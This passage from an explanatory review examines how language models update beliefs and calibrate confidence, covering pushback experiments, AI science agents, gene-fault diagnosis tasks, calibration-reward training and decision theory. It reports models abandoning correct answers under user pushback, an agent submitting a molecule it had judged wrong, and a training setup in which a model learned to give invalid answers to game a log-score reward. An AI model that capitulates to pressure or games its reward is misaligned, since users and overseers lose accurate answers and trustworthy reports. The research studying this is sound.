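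*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) tested two small models on questions that, unlike those moral questions, had agreed right answers. It found that pushback made the models replace 42% and 43% of their right answers with wrong ones, but correct only 12.5% and 14% of their wrong ones. At those rates, a model that starts with 60 right answers out of 100 ends up with about 40. A follow-up, *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), reports that the two rates become equal in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Even at equal rates, pushback lowers the accuracy of a model that is usually right. If both rates are 20%, a model with 90 right answers out of 100 loses 18 and gains two.

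### Supplied text against stored knowledge

When the prompt contradicts what a model learnt in training, the model often goes along with the prompt. In Shapira and colleagues' tests, the models were especially likely to adopt a wrong answer that came from a lookup tool. Most were nearly as likely to adopt it when the user merely reported what the tool had returned.

*Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) found that models also abandon correct answers when a wrong one appears in the prompt without a source. Models that started out more than 99% confident still switched in 52% to 70% of cases. After switching, models gave the new answer an average probability of 0.92. Going from 99% confidence in one answer to 92% in another requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of more than 1,000, and an unsourced sentence is not evidence that strong. Users can't detect the switch from the model's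 confidence, because the model is also highly confident in the new answer.

But stored knowledge sometimes overrides plain evidence. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* describes a YouTuber who asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok what would happen if he held a pen horizontally with both hands and let go of one end. All three predicted that the free end would drop. He then showed them live video of himself holding the pen level with one hand, and ChatGPT replied that it had seen the pen "rotate exactly as expected". The chatbots could identify the pen's colour and brand, so they were receiving at least some of the visual information. This looks like a trapped prior, but a few videos can't establish how common the problem is, or whether the chatbots received enough frames to follow the movement.

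### Agents that don't use their own results

Agents that run experiments have to decide for themselves which results matter. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight areas, such as identifying the metals dissolved in a solution. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-OSS-120B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then annotated 626 records of their work, marking each hypothesis, test and piece of evidence and linking related ones.

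In 68% of the annotated records, the agent collected at least one piece of evidence and never used it. In 26%, contrary evidence led the agent to a new hypothesis. The 26% is a share of all the records, some of which may have contained nothing that called for a revision, but Science News reported it as how often agents used contradictory evidence to change their output.

The results for each model show why these figures are hard to interpret.

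| Share of records in which the agent... | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| left some evidence unused | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| adopted a new hypothesis after contrary evidence | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| left a contradiction unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |

Claude performed best on the tasks and had the highest shares of both records with unused evidence and records with revisions. An agent that collects more results has more chances to leave some unused and to make revisions. Some unused results may also have been unimportant, since 82% of records from routine workflows had unused evidence, compared with 60% from tasks that required testing hypotheses.

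The annotation may also have missed evidence that the agents did use. Claude was told to mark only links that the text supported and to leave out doubtful ones, so an agent that used a result without mentioning it would appear to have ignored it. Three experts reviewed 25 of the records and agreed with 95.7% of Claude's annotations, but agreement with the links Claude marked doesn't show that it found all of them.

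Some individual failures are clear. In one task, an agent built on Claude obtained a list of 20 possible molecules that included the right one, then ignored the list and guessed other structures one at a time. In another, Claude compared a simulated spectrum with the real one, saw six hydrogen atoms where there should have been three, and wrote that its proposed molecule must be wrong. It then submitted that molecule anyway, reasoning that simulations can contain errors.

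One of the researchers, N. M. Anoop Krishnan, told Science News that the AI "refuses to change the hypothesis or the plan" even when the evidence is clear. That describes the second case well, but an agent that doesn't understand what a result implies would also keep its hypothesis, and its behavior would look much the same.

### Finding the step that fails

Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026), in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, used simulated organisms to distinguish between these explanations. Each organism had 20 genes with invented names, three external signals, three measurable traits and one hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity. An agent could run up to 31 experiments, raising, lowering or blocking genes and observing the traits. It then had to name the fault and propose a treatment.

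Claude Opus 4.6 cured all 20 organisms in one set but scored only 55% on diagnosis. A treatment can work without a correct diagnosis if it adjusts a gene that the fault affects. The other six models also did better at treatment than at diagnosis.

A given model did no better in its longer sessions than in its shorter ones, so running too few experiments didn't explain the wrong diagnoses. Missing evidence didn't explain them either, because the available experiments could identify the fault in 53 of the 60 organisms in the full study. The researchers looked closely at 43 organisms where another fault would at first look the same but an experiment could tell the two apart. Agents ran at least one such experiment in 91% of sessions, usually with plenty of time left to use the result, but made the right diagnosis in only 30% of those sessions.

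The gap between 91% and 30% somewhat overstates the failure. Organisms with lookalike faults had 2.3 of them on average, so an experiment that ruled out one might leave another possible. The researchers therefore gave seven models prepared evidence and gradually reduced the help that came with it.

| What the model received | Correct responses, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| One decisive result, two possible faults and the result each predicts | 97–100% |
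| The same, with a working hypothesis that the result contradicts | 94–100% |
| A full record of experiments, two possible faults and the results each predicts | 88–100% |
| The full record and two possible faults, but no predictions | 51–74% |
| The full record only | 37–77% |
| No prepared record; the model ran its own experiments | 9–58% |

In the second row, the correct response was to give up the working hypothesis, and the models nearly always did. They could also find the decisive result in a long record (third row). Accuracy fell sharply when they had to work out for themselves how each fault would affect the traits. The weakest models did no better than guessing between the two options, which would be right half the time.

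A reasoner that can't work out how probable a result is under each hypothesis can't tell which one the result supports, so it may keep a false belief even if it is willing to change its mind. In one session, an agent ran three experiments on a gene it suspected, and each result fitted the true fault better. It ran 14 more experiments and still blamed the gene. The models' difficulty with predictions is a more likely explanation than stubbornness, which would imply that the agent recognised the evidence against its belief and kept the belief regardless.

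The models also revised when they shouldn't have. When a result was too close to call, they gave up their working hypothesis in 5 to 13 of 43 cases, depending on the model. Telling them to be more open-minded could make this error worse.

Agents that both raised and lowered the activity of the faulty gene before diagnosing it were right 71% of the time, compared with 4% for those that changed it in only one direction. Changing it in both directions may make the fault's effects easier to work out. But an agent that already suspects the right gene is more likely to test it thoroughly, so the difference doesn't show that testing both directions led to the correct diagnoses.

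The explanation also doesn't account for some results. Qwen 3.5 named the fault from the full record 77% of the time but chose correctly between two faults only 53% of the time, although the second task should be easier. The researchers also asked for brief reasoning and limited each reply to 1,024 tokens, which left little room to predict how a network of 20 genes would behave. A model that could think for longer might do better. The task is also hard for conventional software, as a program that blocked and boosted every gene scored only 10% on diagnosis.

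### When the world changes

Evidence can also contradict a belief because the facts have changed since the reasoner formed it. In *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had three models play 250 rounds of a game. In each round, the model chose one of two planets and won or lost 100 coins. One planet won 80% of the time and the other 20%. Sometimes the odds became even or the planets swapped odds. The researchers told the models that this could happen and showed them all their earlier results, but required them to answer with a single letter.

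The table shows the results when the changes followed a fixed cycle, alongside data from people.

| Player | Switched after a loss | Rounds spent on the old favourite after a swap | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.5% | 19.6 | 84 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.5% | 7.2 | 126 |
| GPT-5.2 | 24.1% | 7.3 | 120 |
| People | 49.5% | 2.9 | 137 |

Staying after one loss can be the right choice. Suppose a player is 95% sure that her planet is the one that pays 80% of the time. A loss is four times as likely if the planets have swapped, so her confidence should fall to 83% after one loss, 54% after two and 23% after three. Seven rounds on the bad planet would usually bring five or six losses, so Gemini and GPT-5.2 were probably too slow to switch. DeepSeek was much slower, but no set of odds lasted longer than about 16 rounds, so its figure includes rounds after the odds had changed again.

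When the order of the changes was random, the models stayed even longer but won more often. Wang and colleagues conclude that a model can behave rigidly and still get good results. But by their definition, a player also counts as persisting if the same planet becomes the favourite again after a period of even odds, and in that case staying is the right choice.

The researchers also fitted a simple learning model to the choices. It suggests that DeepSeek learnt almost nothing from losses, while Gemini learnt about as much from losses as from wins but followed its current estimate very consistently. In a more complex version of the learning model, Gemini learnt less from losses than from wins, so the explanation for its rigidity is less certain.

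### Not noticing, misjudging and refusing

A reasoner can keep a belief because it didn't notice the evidence against it, misjudged the evidence's weight or refused to act on it. The agent that never used its list of 20 molecules is the clearest case of not noticing. DeepSeek's indifference to losses may be another, but a one-letter answer can't show whether the model overlooked the losses or dismissed them as bad luck.

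In most of the other cases, including sycophancy and the wrong diagnoses, models misjudge the weight of the evidence. How far they over-react or under-react can vary from one piece of evidence to the next. Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, asked Llama-3.1-70B to estimate an opponent's cards in two-player poker and compared its answers with exact calculations. Its updates were three to six times too large, and their size was almost unrelated to the strength of the evidence (a correlation of about 0.06). Shrinking every update would make such a model less erratic, but no better at telling strong evidence from weak. Akke and colleagues found that models over-react to experimental results on average, which could hide the same problem, because an average doesn't show whether the largest updates followed the strongest evidence.

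Refusal is the hardest to establish, because the reasoner has to recognise that the evidence counts against its belief and keep the belief anyway. Claude's rejected molecule is the closest example. Simulations do contain errors, but that is an unlikely excuse here because the number of hydrogen atoms follows from the proposed structure. Gemma's tendency to keep its own answers is a weaker example, because the model may have treated an earlier answer as a sign of evidence no longer available to it. The entrenchment that He and colleagues found in chains of thought could have a similar cause.

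Gogleva and colleagues' method can distinguish these faults. An experimenter first points out the evidence, then supplies what each hypothesis predicts. If the model changes its belief after the first step, it had overlooked the evidence. If it does so only after the second, it had failed to work out what the evidence meant. A model that doesn't change its answer after either step is more accurately called stubborn.

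## What makes a model better calibrated or more willing to revise?

Most remedies that researchers have tested change a model's stated confidence, and only a few are meant to change how it responds to evidence. The simplest correct the confidence estimates afterwards without changing the model. Others train the model to give more accurate estimates or to update better on evidence, and some change only the steps it follows when working on a question.

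### Correcting the numbers afterwards

Suppose a model's answers at 90% confidence are right 70% of the time, and its answers at 60% are right 60% of the time. A user who knows this can read every 90% as 70%. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling do the same with a smooth curve, which a researcher fits to answers that someone has already marked right or wrong. Both work on the log-odds of a confidence q, ln(q / (1 − q)), which are 2.2 for 90% and 0.41 for 60%:

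temperature scaling: new log-odds = old log-odds / T

Platt scaling: new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

The researcher chooses T, or a and b, to give the best log score on the marked answers. If 60 answers have 90% confidence and 40 have 60%, the best T is about 2.5. This turns 90% into 71%, which is nearly right, but also turns 60% into 54%. Platt scaling adjusts two numbers, so it can fit both groups exactly, with a at 0.25 and b at 0.31.

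Neither method makes a model better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. If a is positive, scaling keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so AUROC stays at 0.55 in this example. When a model chooses among several options, temperature scaling can slightly change how the questions rank by confidence, but it never changes which option gets the highest confidence on a question.

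The curve may also fail on a new task. The larger model in the *CALIBER* experiments seems to have stated nearly 100% confidence on every test after RLVR. It was right on 83.3% of math problems and 5.1% of SimpleQA questions. A curve fitted to the math problems would lower its confidence to about 83%, which is still about 78 points too high for SimpleQA.

A more powerful option is to train a second model to read each question and answer and estimate the chance that the answer is right. Unlike scaling, this can improve discrimination. Damani and colleagues trained one to judge a model's answers on HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several paragraphs. AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.66 and calibration error fell from 0.37 to 0.07. On six unfamiliar tests, though, AUROC was only 0.58 and calibration error was 0.24. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) found a steeper drop with a similar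 estimator, from an AUROC of 0.72 on math to 0.51 on other subjects.

All these methods correct only stated confidence. Scaling does change the size of every apparent update. Setting a to 0.25, for example, turns a 16-fold change in the odds into a twofold one, which could help a model that over-reacts to everything equally. But in the experiments with an invented adviser, Gemma over-reacted much more to opposing advice than to supporting advice, so no single value of a would correct both.

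### Paying a model for honest confidence

Damani and colleagues made the reward depend on stated confidence as well as correctness, in a method they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model writes its reasoning and answer, then an analysis of what could be wrong, and finally a confidence q. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = c − (q − c)²

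The first term is the ordinary RLVR reward, and the second subtracts the Brier score. The table shows the reward a model gets for an answer that has a 30% chance of being right.

| Confidence stated | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | −1 | −0.40 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Plain RLVR would give an average of 0.3 in every row. Under RLCR, the average reward for an answer with probability p of being right is

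p² − (q − p)²

The second term disappears when the model states q = p, so reporting its confidence honestly earns the most, p². Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36, compared with 0.09 for one with a 30% chance. A deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence earns nothing.

That last safeguard fails if the log score replaces the Brier score. An honest model would then earn, on average,

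p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

which is −0.31 when p is 0.3. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence still earns zero, so the model does better by giving up. Only answers with more than about a 65% chance of being right are worth attempting.

Increasing the reward for correctness reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the log score has no upper limit. With ten points for a right answer, a model would still score better on average by giving up when its chance of success was below about one in 8,000.

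Damani and colleagues confirmed the problem with a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from a distribution over five options and could either predict the next draw or give an invalid answer. After training with the Brier score, it was right 34.4% of the time. After training with the log score, it gave the invalid answer almost every time and was never right. On HotpotQA, however, the model trained with the log score got 59.5% right, compared with 62.1% for the model trained with the Brier score.

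Another approach gives partial credit for saying "I don't know". If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and "I don't know" 0.5, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 50%. In the same study, this reward lowered calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.31. The reward teaches a model to judge whether its chance of being right is above 50%, but not to distinguish a 60% chance from a 95% one.

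### How well the new reward works

In their main experiments, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model with about 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. For each question, they removed none, one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer it. They then tested the model on HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present, and on six unfamiliar tests of math, science, general knowledge and common sense.

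| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: ECE | Unfamiliar tests: accuracy | Unfamiliar tests: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On familiar questions, RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error with little loss of accuracy. On the unfamiliar tests, it reduced the average error from 46 points to 21, but a user still couldn't treat the stated confidence as accurate. The improvement was also smaller in a newer model, Qwen3-8B, where calibration error on HotpotQA was 36 points after RLVR and 23 after RLCR.

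Most of the benefit came from the reward. Asking the RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty, without further training, lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. Telling the RLCR model to skip the analysis raised its error from 0.03 to 0.09, but shortened its responses by more than half.

RLCR also made the models' beliefs more consistent. If a question has only one right answer, a model's confidence levels for the different answers it gives on repeated tries shouldn't add up to more than 100%. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model's total was usually close to 100%. On unfamiliar tests, its total often exceeded 100%, but by less than the RLVR model's did.

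RLCR is designed to correct stated confidence, but it might also improve updating, because a proper scoring rule rewards the use of evidence. The forgetful forecaster who always says 75% is perfectly calibrated, yet her Brier score stays at 0.19, and remembering all ten signals would lower it considerably. Damani and colleagues also removed paragraphs from the training questions, so the model got a higher reward if it lowered its confidence when evidence was missing. But they compared confidence with accuracy across questions, and didn't measure how far the model's confidence moves when it first sees a question without a key paragraph and then receives that paragraph.

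### Does calibration cost accuracy?

Three later studies ran RLCR and found that it lowered accuracy compared with plain RLVR. The table shows accuracy on math, and the last column gives the result for each study's own method.

| Study | Model | RLVR | RLCR | Study's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 72.9% | 72.7% | (RLCR) |
| Ma, Wen and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 57.4% | 56.5% | 60.8% |
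| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 70.6% | 68.2% | 75.3% (one run) |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% | 54.8% | 56.5% |
| Lee and Lee | Llama-8B | 59.5% | 52.1% | 56.7% |

The size of the accuracy loss depends on the comparison. Ma, Wen and colleagues report that their RLVR model scored 57.4% when it also had to state its confidence and 60.4% when it only had to answer. RLCR therefore appears to lower accuracy by either one point or four, and the larger figure includes the effect of asking for a confidence at all. The loss was greatest on hard problems. On the 2024 AIME, accuracy was 32.8% with RLCR and 40.0% for the RLVR model that stated its confidence. On the easier MATH-500, RLCR did slightly better, at 90.2% against 88.0%.

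These losses don't contradict the proof that RLCR rewards accuracy, because the proof covers only the best possible behaviour, not how quickly training finds it. Raising an answer's chance of being right from 10% to 20% adds 0.10 to the average reward under RLVR but only 0.03 under RLCR, assuming the model's stated confidence matches that chance. Raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17 under RLCR. RLCR therefore rewards improvement on hard problems less than RLVR does. This may be only part of the explanation, because many training methods rescale the rewards within each question, which would cancel much of the difference.

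Ma, Wen and colleagues give another explanation. Suppose a model is overconfident, but its more confident attempts at a problem are right more often than its less confident ones. Training can lower the model's average confidence by making the confident attempts rarer, but then its accuracy falls too. They prove that in this case, the change that most improves accuracy partly opposes the change that most improves calibration.

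### Separating the answer from the confidence

Ma, Wen and colleagues use separate rewards for correctness and confidence. The correctness reward affects only the tokens of the reasoning and answer, while the confidence reward affects only the tokens that state the confidence. The confidence reward depends on how the stated confidence compares with a target that combines the result of that attempt with the success rate across eight attempts at the same question. The success rate varies less than a single result, which is always either 0 or 1.

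In the paper's tests, this method had the best accuracy in the table's second row and lowered calibration error from 0.372 to 0.128. But its reward uses the absolute difference between confidence and target, which isn't a proper scoring rule. Suppose the model succeeds on 70% of its attempts at a question and can't distinguish them from its failures. If the two parts of the target have equal weight, the target is about 85% after a success and 35% after a failure. The model minimises its average error by always reporting 85% confidence, so the method still rewards some overconfidence.

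Fan and colleagues keep the separate rewards but change how the model reports its confidence. In RLCR and in Ma, Wen and colleagues' method, the model writes a number sampled at random from its token probabilities. If a model reports 70% half of the time and 90% the other half when the right figure is 80%, the randomness adds 0.01 to its average Brier score. Training is also indirect, because the reward scores the chosen number without indicating whether it should be higher or lower.

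Fan and colleagues instead reserve two tokens, one for high confidence and one for low. The confidence is the probability of the first token divided by the combined probability of both. This ratio changes smoothly with the model's parameters, so training can calculate how to adjust each parameter slightly to bring the ratio closer to the target. They use squared error, which removes the incentive to exaggerate in the 70% example. Mixing in the success rate for the whole question still pulls the confidence towards that rate. An attempt that looks 90% likely to be right, on a question the model solves 70% of the time, would get a confidence of about 81%.

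The method also gives more weight in training to surprising results, such as confident mistakes and unexpected successes. In one run, math accuracy was 75.3% with this weighting and 72.1% without it.

The finer scale makes the confidence scores more useful for deciding which answers to trust. On math, the new method gave users 372 possible confidence thresholds, compared with 15 for RLCR. Among the half of its answers each model was most confident in, 98.6% were right with the new method and 95.2% with RLCR. When models were trained on code and tested on math, the calibration error was 0.117 with the new method, 0.170 with RLCR and 0.335 with RLVR.

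Fan and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with Ma, Wen and colleagues' method, with less success than the original study reported. The trained model's calibration error on math was 0.217, no better than the 0.199 they found with plain RLVR. The two studies used different test sets and training settings, but their disagreement is a reason to wait for independent tests of any new method, including Fan and colleagues' own.

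### Rewarding doubt about the reasoning

Lee and Lee's method asks the model for separate numbers for its confidence in its answer and in its reasoning. It adds two penalties to the RLCR reward, neither of which requires checking whether the reasoning was sound. The model loses points for any gap between the two numbers if its answer is right, and for confidence in its reasoning if its answer is wrong.

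Accuracy was nearly the same as with RLVR on Qwen2.5-7B, but about three points lower on a Llama model. On subjects unlike the training data, Qwen2.5-7B had a calibration error of 0.16, compared with 0.20 with RLCR.

That improvement probably comes from lower confidence on right and wrong answers alike, because AUROC on those subjects was 0.54 for both methods, barely better than chance. The penalties favor understated confidence. If both had a weight of 0.5, a model with a 70% chance of being right would get the highest expected reward by stating about 63%. When Lee and Lee removed the penalty for wrong answers, calibration error on unfamiliar subjects rose to 0.21, while AUROC stayed almost the same. Building in some underconfidence can help on unfamiliar tasks, where models are usually overconfident, but it would do harm on tasks that a model does well.

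These follow-ups all target stated confidence, and none tested whether a model revises its beliefs by the right amount given new evidence. They also used models with at most about 8 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the largest systems.

### Teaching a model to update

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu et al., 2025) targets belief updating directly. In each of several rounds, a model recommended the flight it thought a simulated user would prefer, then learnt which one the user chose. An ideal reasoner would infer the user's preferences from these choices, but the models' recommendations improved much less over the rounds than they should have.

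The researchers then trained the models to imitate a program that followed Bayes' rule exactly. The program's early guesses were often wrong, because one or two choices reveal little about a user's preferences. If a user picks a flight that is both the cheapest and the shortest, for example, they may care about price or about time, and the program's next guess reflects both possibilities. Imitating these guesses worked better than training on the user's true choices, which show the right answer but not what a reasoner could have inferred at that point. The improvement also carried over to hotel recommendations and online shopping.

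This is the most direct evidence that training can repair updating. The training's main limitation is that someone has to be able to calculate the correct update. Researchers can easily do that for a simulated user whose possible tastes they chose, but nobody has an exact Bayesian program for judging a new scientific theory. The hotel and flight tasks are also similar, so transfer between them doesn't show that a model would respond better to evidence about, say, a faulty gene.

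### Can stable beliefs become rigid ones?

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models to satisfy the martingale property. They asked a model the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers visible. Those earlier answers contain no new evidence, so the model's average probabilities shouldn't change. In their example, Llama-3.1-8B's average probabilities shifted noticeably over roughly the first five answers and then settled.

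Two methods reduced this drift. The first added to the prompt a few "seed" answers that the model had produced independently when asked the question in the ordinary way. The second trained the model further to make its early probabilities match the average of its later ones. The methods worked best together.

However, a model can settle on a false belief. Without training or seed answers, Llama scored 50.0% on a common-sense test after answering repeatedly, compared with 78.0% when it answered once in the ordinary way. Because the training target comes from the model's own later answers, the method stabilizes beliefs whether or not they are correct, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge.

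The effect on calibration was mixed. The table gives Llama's calibration error on three multiple-choice tests, where lower is better.

| Method | TinyMMLU | AI2-ARC | CSQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary answer | 0.246 | 0.125 | 0.107 |
| Training and one seed answer | 0.123 | 0.194 | 0.114 |
| Training and five seed answers | 0.157 | 0.085 | 0.067 |

With five seed answers, calibration improved on all three tests, but with only one it got worse on two of them. Accuracy stayed within about a point of the ordinary method's in every case.

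This kind of training could make a model rigid, because a belief that never changes satisfies the martingale property. The model might learn to ignore its own earlier answers, which would be correct, or to give less weight to everything in the prompt, including real evidence. Both would score equally well in training. Kim and colleagues' main experiments used only the model's own answers, so they can't distinguish the two.

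The training still allows a belief to change, though. Suppose a model gives option A a 60% chance. If it writes "A", its confidence rises to 80%, and if it writes "B", its confidence falls to 30%. The average is still 60%, so the model satisfies the martingale property even though it wrongly treats its own answers as evidence. The method removes one fault in updating, predictable drift, but a model could still be too rigid or too easily swayed. An experimenter could check for rigidity before and after training by giving the model evidence of known strength, as Kumaran and colleagues did with their invented adviser.

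### Changing the procedure instead of the model

Several remedies that need no training have experimental support. Telling an agent to look for bugs reduced its overconfidence, but there was only weak evidence that its judgement improved. Hiding a model's first answer from it removed the extra confidence that came from seeing that answer, but also made the model more likely to be swayed by bad advice. Hiding answers is therefore safer when a model reconsiders a question alone than when someone is arguing with it.

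Users can also combine several attempts. Damani and colleagues had their RLCR model answer each question repeatedly and weighted each answer by its stated confidence. This was more accurate than a majority vote or choosing the most confident answer. Averaging the confidence from several separate analyses of the same answer improved the Brier score only modestly, because the model usually reached a similar figure each time. Neither method addresses how the model updates its beliefs.

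The most promising way to help a model update its beliefs is to write down what each rival hypothesis predicts. In Gogleva and colleagues' experiments with simulated organisms, models did much better at choosing between two faults when the prompt included these predictions. But the researchers supplied the predictions, and the models had failed at working them out themselves, so it is an open question whether a model can get the same benefit by writing its own.

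In one full version of this procedure, the agent lists its hypotheses, including "none of these", and gives each a credence. For each experiment it could run, it writes down how probable each result would be under each hypothesis, then chooses the experiment whose predictions differ the most between hypotheses. After seeing the result, it multiplies each hypothesis's credence by the probability it wrote down for that result and rescales the products to add up to 100%.

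Suppose an agent assigns an 80% chance to gene A being faulty, 15% to gene B, and 5% to anything else. It can run one of two tests, each of which can be positive or negative.

| Hypothesis | Credence before | Chance of a positive result, test 1 | Chance of a positive result, test 2 | Credence after a negative result, test 1 | Credence after a negative result, test 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene A | 80% | 90% | 90% | 63% | 33% |
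| Gene B | 15% | 85% | 10% | 18% | 56% |
| Something else | 5% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |

An agent looking for support might choose either test, because gene A predicts a positive result on both. A positive result on the first test would raise credence in gene A only from 80% to about 83%, because its main rival, gene B, predicts nearly the same thing. Only the second test is a serious attempt to refute gene A in favour of gene B, since a negative result would make gene B the leading hypothesis.

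Writing down in advance how likely each result is under each hypothesis would make it harder for the agent to explain away an unwelcome result. It should also discourage over-reaction, because a result that is about equally likely under every hypothesis barely changes the agent's credences. Keeping "something else" on the list of hypotheses would guard against a missing one. The procedure could therefore improve both the agent's updating and its final stated confidence.

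These benefits follow from Bayes' rule only if the written probabilities are accurate, and models may be bad at estimating them. In Pal and colleagues' diabetes experiment, the models' stated posteriors were far from those implied by their own estimates. An agent that followed its written figures would be more consistent, but it might be wrong more often than one that relied on its overall impression. A fair trial would compare the two on problems with known answers and include some results that should not change the agent's beliefs.

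## How should a reasoner balance staying open to revision against acting decisively?

Acting on a belief doesn't require certainty. A surgeon who is 90% sure that a patient has appendicitis either operates or doesn't, and if she operates, she should do it as thoroughly as a surgeon who was 99% sure. Her credence is still 90% when she starts, and it should fall if she finds a healthy appendix.

A reasoner goes wrong if it treats its own decision as evidence. The surgeon's choice to operate doesn't make appendicitis more likely. Gemma seems to have made a similar mistake in the experiments with an invented adviser, where seeing its earlier answer made it more confident.

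### When is a credence high enough to act on?

Suppose that, compared with doing nothing, an action gains b if a claim is true and loses c if it is false. With credence p in the claim, the expected gain is

p × b − (1 − p) × c

This is positive when

p > c / (b + c)

If the possible gain and loss are equal, the reasoner should act when it is more than 50% confident that acting will succeed. If the loss is nine times the gain, the threshold rises to 90%, and if the gain is nine times the loss, it falls to 10%.

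Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer brought this rule into medicine in the 1970s. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) shows how a patient's values change the threshold. Suppose a disease seriously harms 25% of untreated patients. Treatment prevents 80% of that harm but seriously harms 1% of those who receive it. The threshold is 0.01 / (0.8 × 0.25), so a doctor should treat anyone with more than a 5% chance of having the disease. If a patient minds harm from the treatment twice as much as harm from the disease, the threshold rises to 10%.

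The threshold also determines how much damage overconfidence does. A doctor who is 95% sure when she should be 80% sure is still right to treat this disease, because both figures are above the threshold. If the treatment were dangerous enough to need 90% confidence, the same error would lead her to treat patients she should leave alone.

### How fast should beliefs move?

Whether a patient has appendicitis today is a fixed fact, but many quantities change while a reasoner is tracking them. The Kalman filter, which the engineer Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, gives the best rate of revision in a simple case. At each step, the quantity drifts by a random amount with variance Q, and the reasoner takes a measurement whose error has variance 1. The reasoner then updates its estimate:

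new estimate = old estimate + K × (measurement − old estimate)

The weight K settles at

K = P / (P + 1), where P = (Q + √(Q² + 4Q)) / 2

P is the variance of the estimate's error just before each measurement. If Q is 0.01, a new measurement should get about 10% of the weight, and if Q is 1, it should get about 62%. A measurement two units above the current estimate should therefore raise that estimate by about 0.2 units in the first case and 1.2 in the second.

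No single rate of revision is right for every question. A reasoner that used the 62% weight on the slowly drifting quantity would have nearly five times the mean squared error of one that used the right weight. Using the 10% weight on the quickly drifting one would result in more than seven times the error of the right weight.

A reasoner that doesn't know the rate of drift can learn about it from its own errors. Its estimate is moving too slowly if measurements keep landing on the same side of it, and too fast if they tend to alternate sides. When the reasoner gives new measurements the right weight, the direction of one error doesn't help predict the direction of the next.

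### When is more evidence worth having?

Suppose an action gains 1 if a claim is true and loses 1 if it is false, and a reasoner is 60% sure of the claim. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.2. A free test that is right 80% of the time would let the reasoner act only after a positive result. The reasoner would then gain 1 with probability 0.48 and lose 1 with probability 0.08, for an expected value of 0.4, so the test is worth 0.2 more than acting at once.

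If the reasoner is 90% sure, the same test would improve its beliefs but have no value for the decision. Even a negative result would leave its credence at 69%, above the 50% threshold, so it would act either way.

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence can never lower the expected value of a decision. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, stresses the theorem's conditions, including that the reasoner must be certain it will update by Bayes' rule. A reasoner that knows it overreacts to evidence may do better without it. Suppose the reasoner is 90% sure, as before, but squares every likelihood ratio. A negative result would then lower its credence to 36%, and it would wrongly decline to act. Its expected value is 0.7 with the free test and 0.8 without it.

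Real tests also have downsides. Pauker and Kassirer's later paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), derives two thresholds for a doctor who could order a test. She should neither test nor treat if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, and should treat without testing if it is above the higher one. If the downside of the 80% test in the example above is 0.05, the thresholds are 25% and 75%. A reasoner should use the test only if its credence is between them.

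### When to stop looking

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a test for evidence that arrives one observation at a time. The reasoner keeps a running total of the evidence for each of two hypotheses and stops when one is far enough ahead.

Suppose two hypotheses start out equally likely, and each observation favors the true one two times in three, so its likelihood ratio is 2. To keep the chance of error below 5%, the odds must reach 19 to 1, which takes a lead of five observations for one hypothesis over the other (32 to 1). To keep it below 0.1%, the odds must reach 999 to 1, which takes a lead of ten (1,024 to 1). A lead of five takes about 14 observations on average, and a lead of ten about 30. A reasoner that fixed the number of observations in advance would need about 30 to match the accuracy of a lead of five, because it couldn't stop early when the evidence was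 clear.

The best lead depends on what a mistake would cost compared with another observation.

| Cost of a wrong decision, in observations | Best lead | Average number of observations | Credence on stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 11 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 8 | 24 | 99.6% |
| 10,000 | 11 | 33 | 99.95% |

If an error would be a hundred times as harmful, a reasoner needs only three times as many observations before deciding. High stakes justify gathering more evidence, but not putting off the decision indefinitely.

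A language model that reconsiders a question ten times in one chain of thought would stop with far too much confidence if it mistook those passes for independent observations.

### Declining to answer

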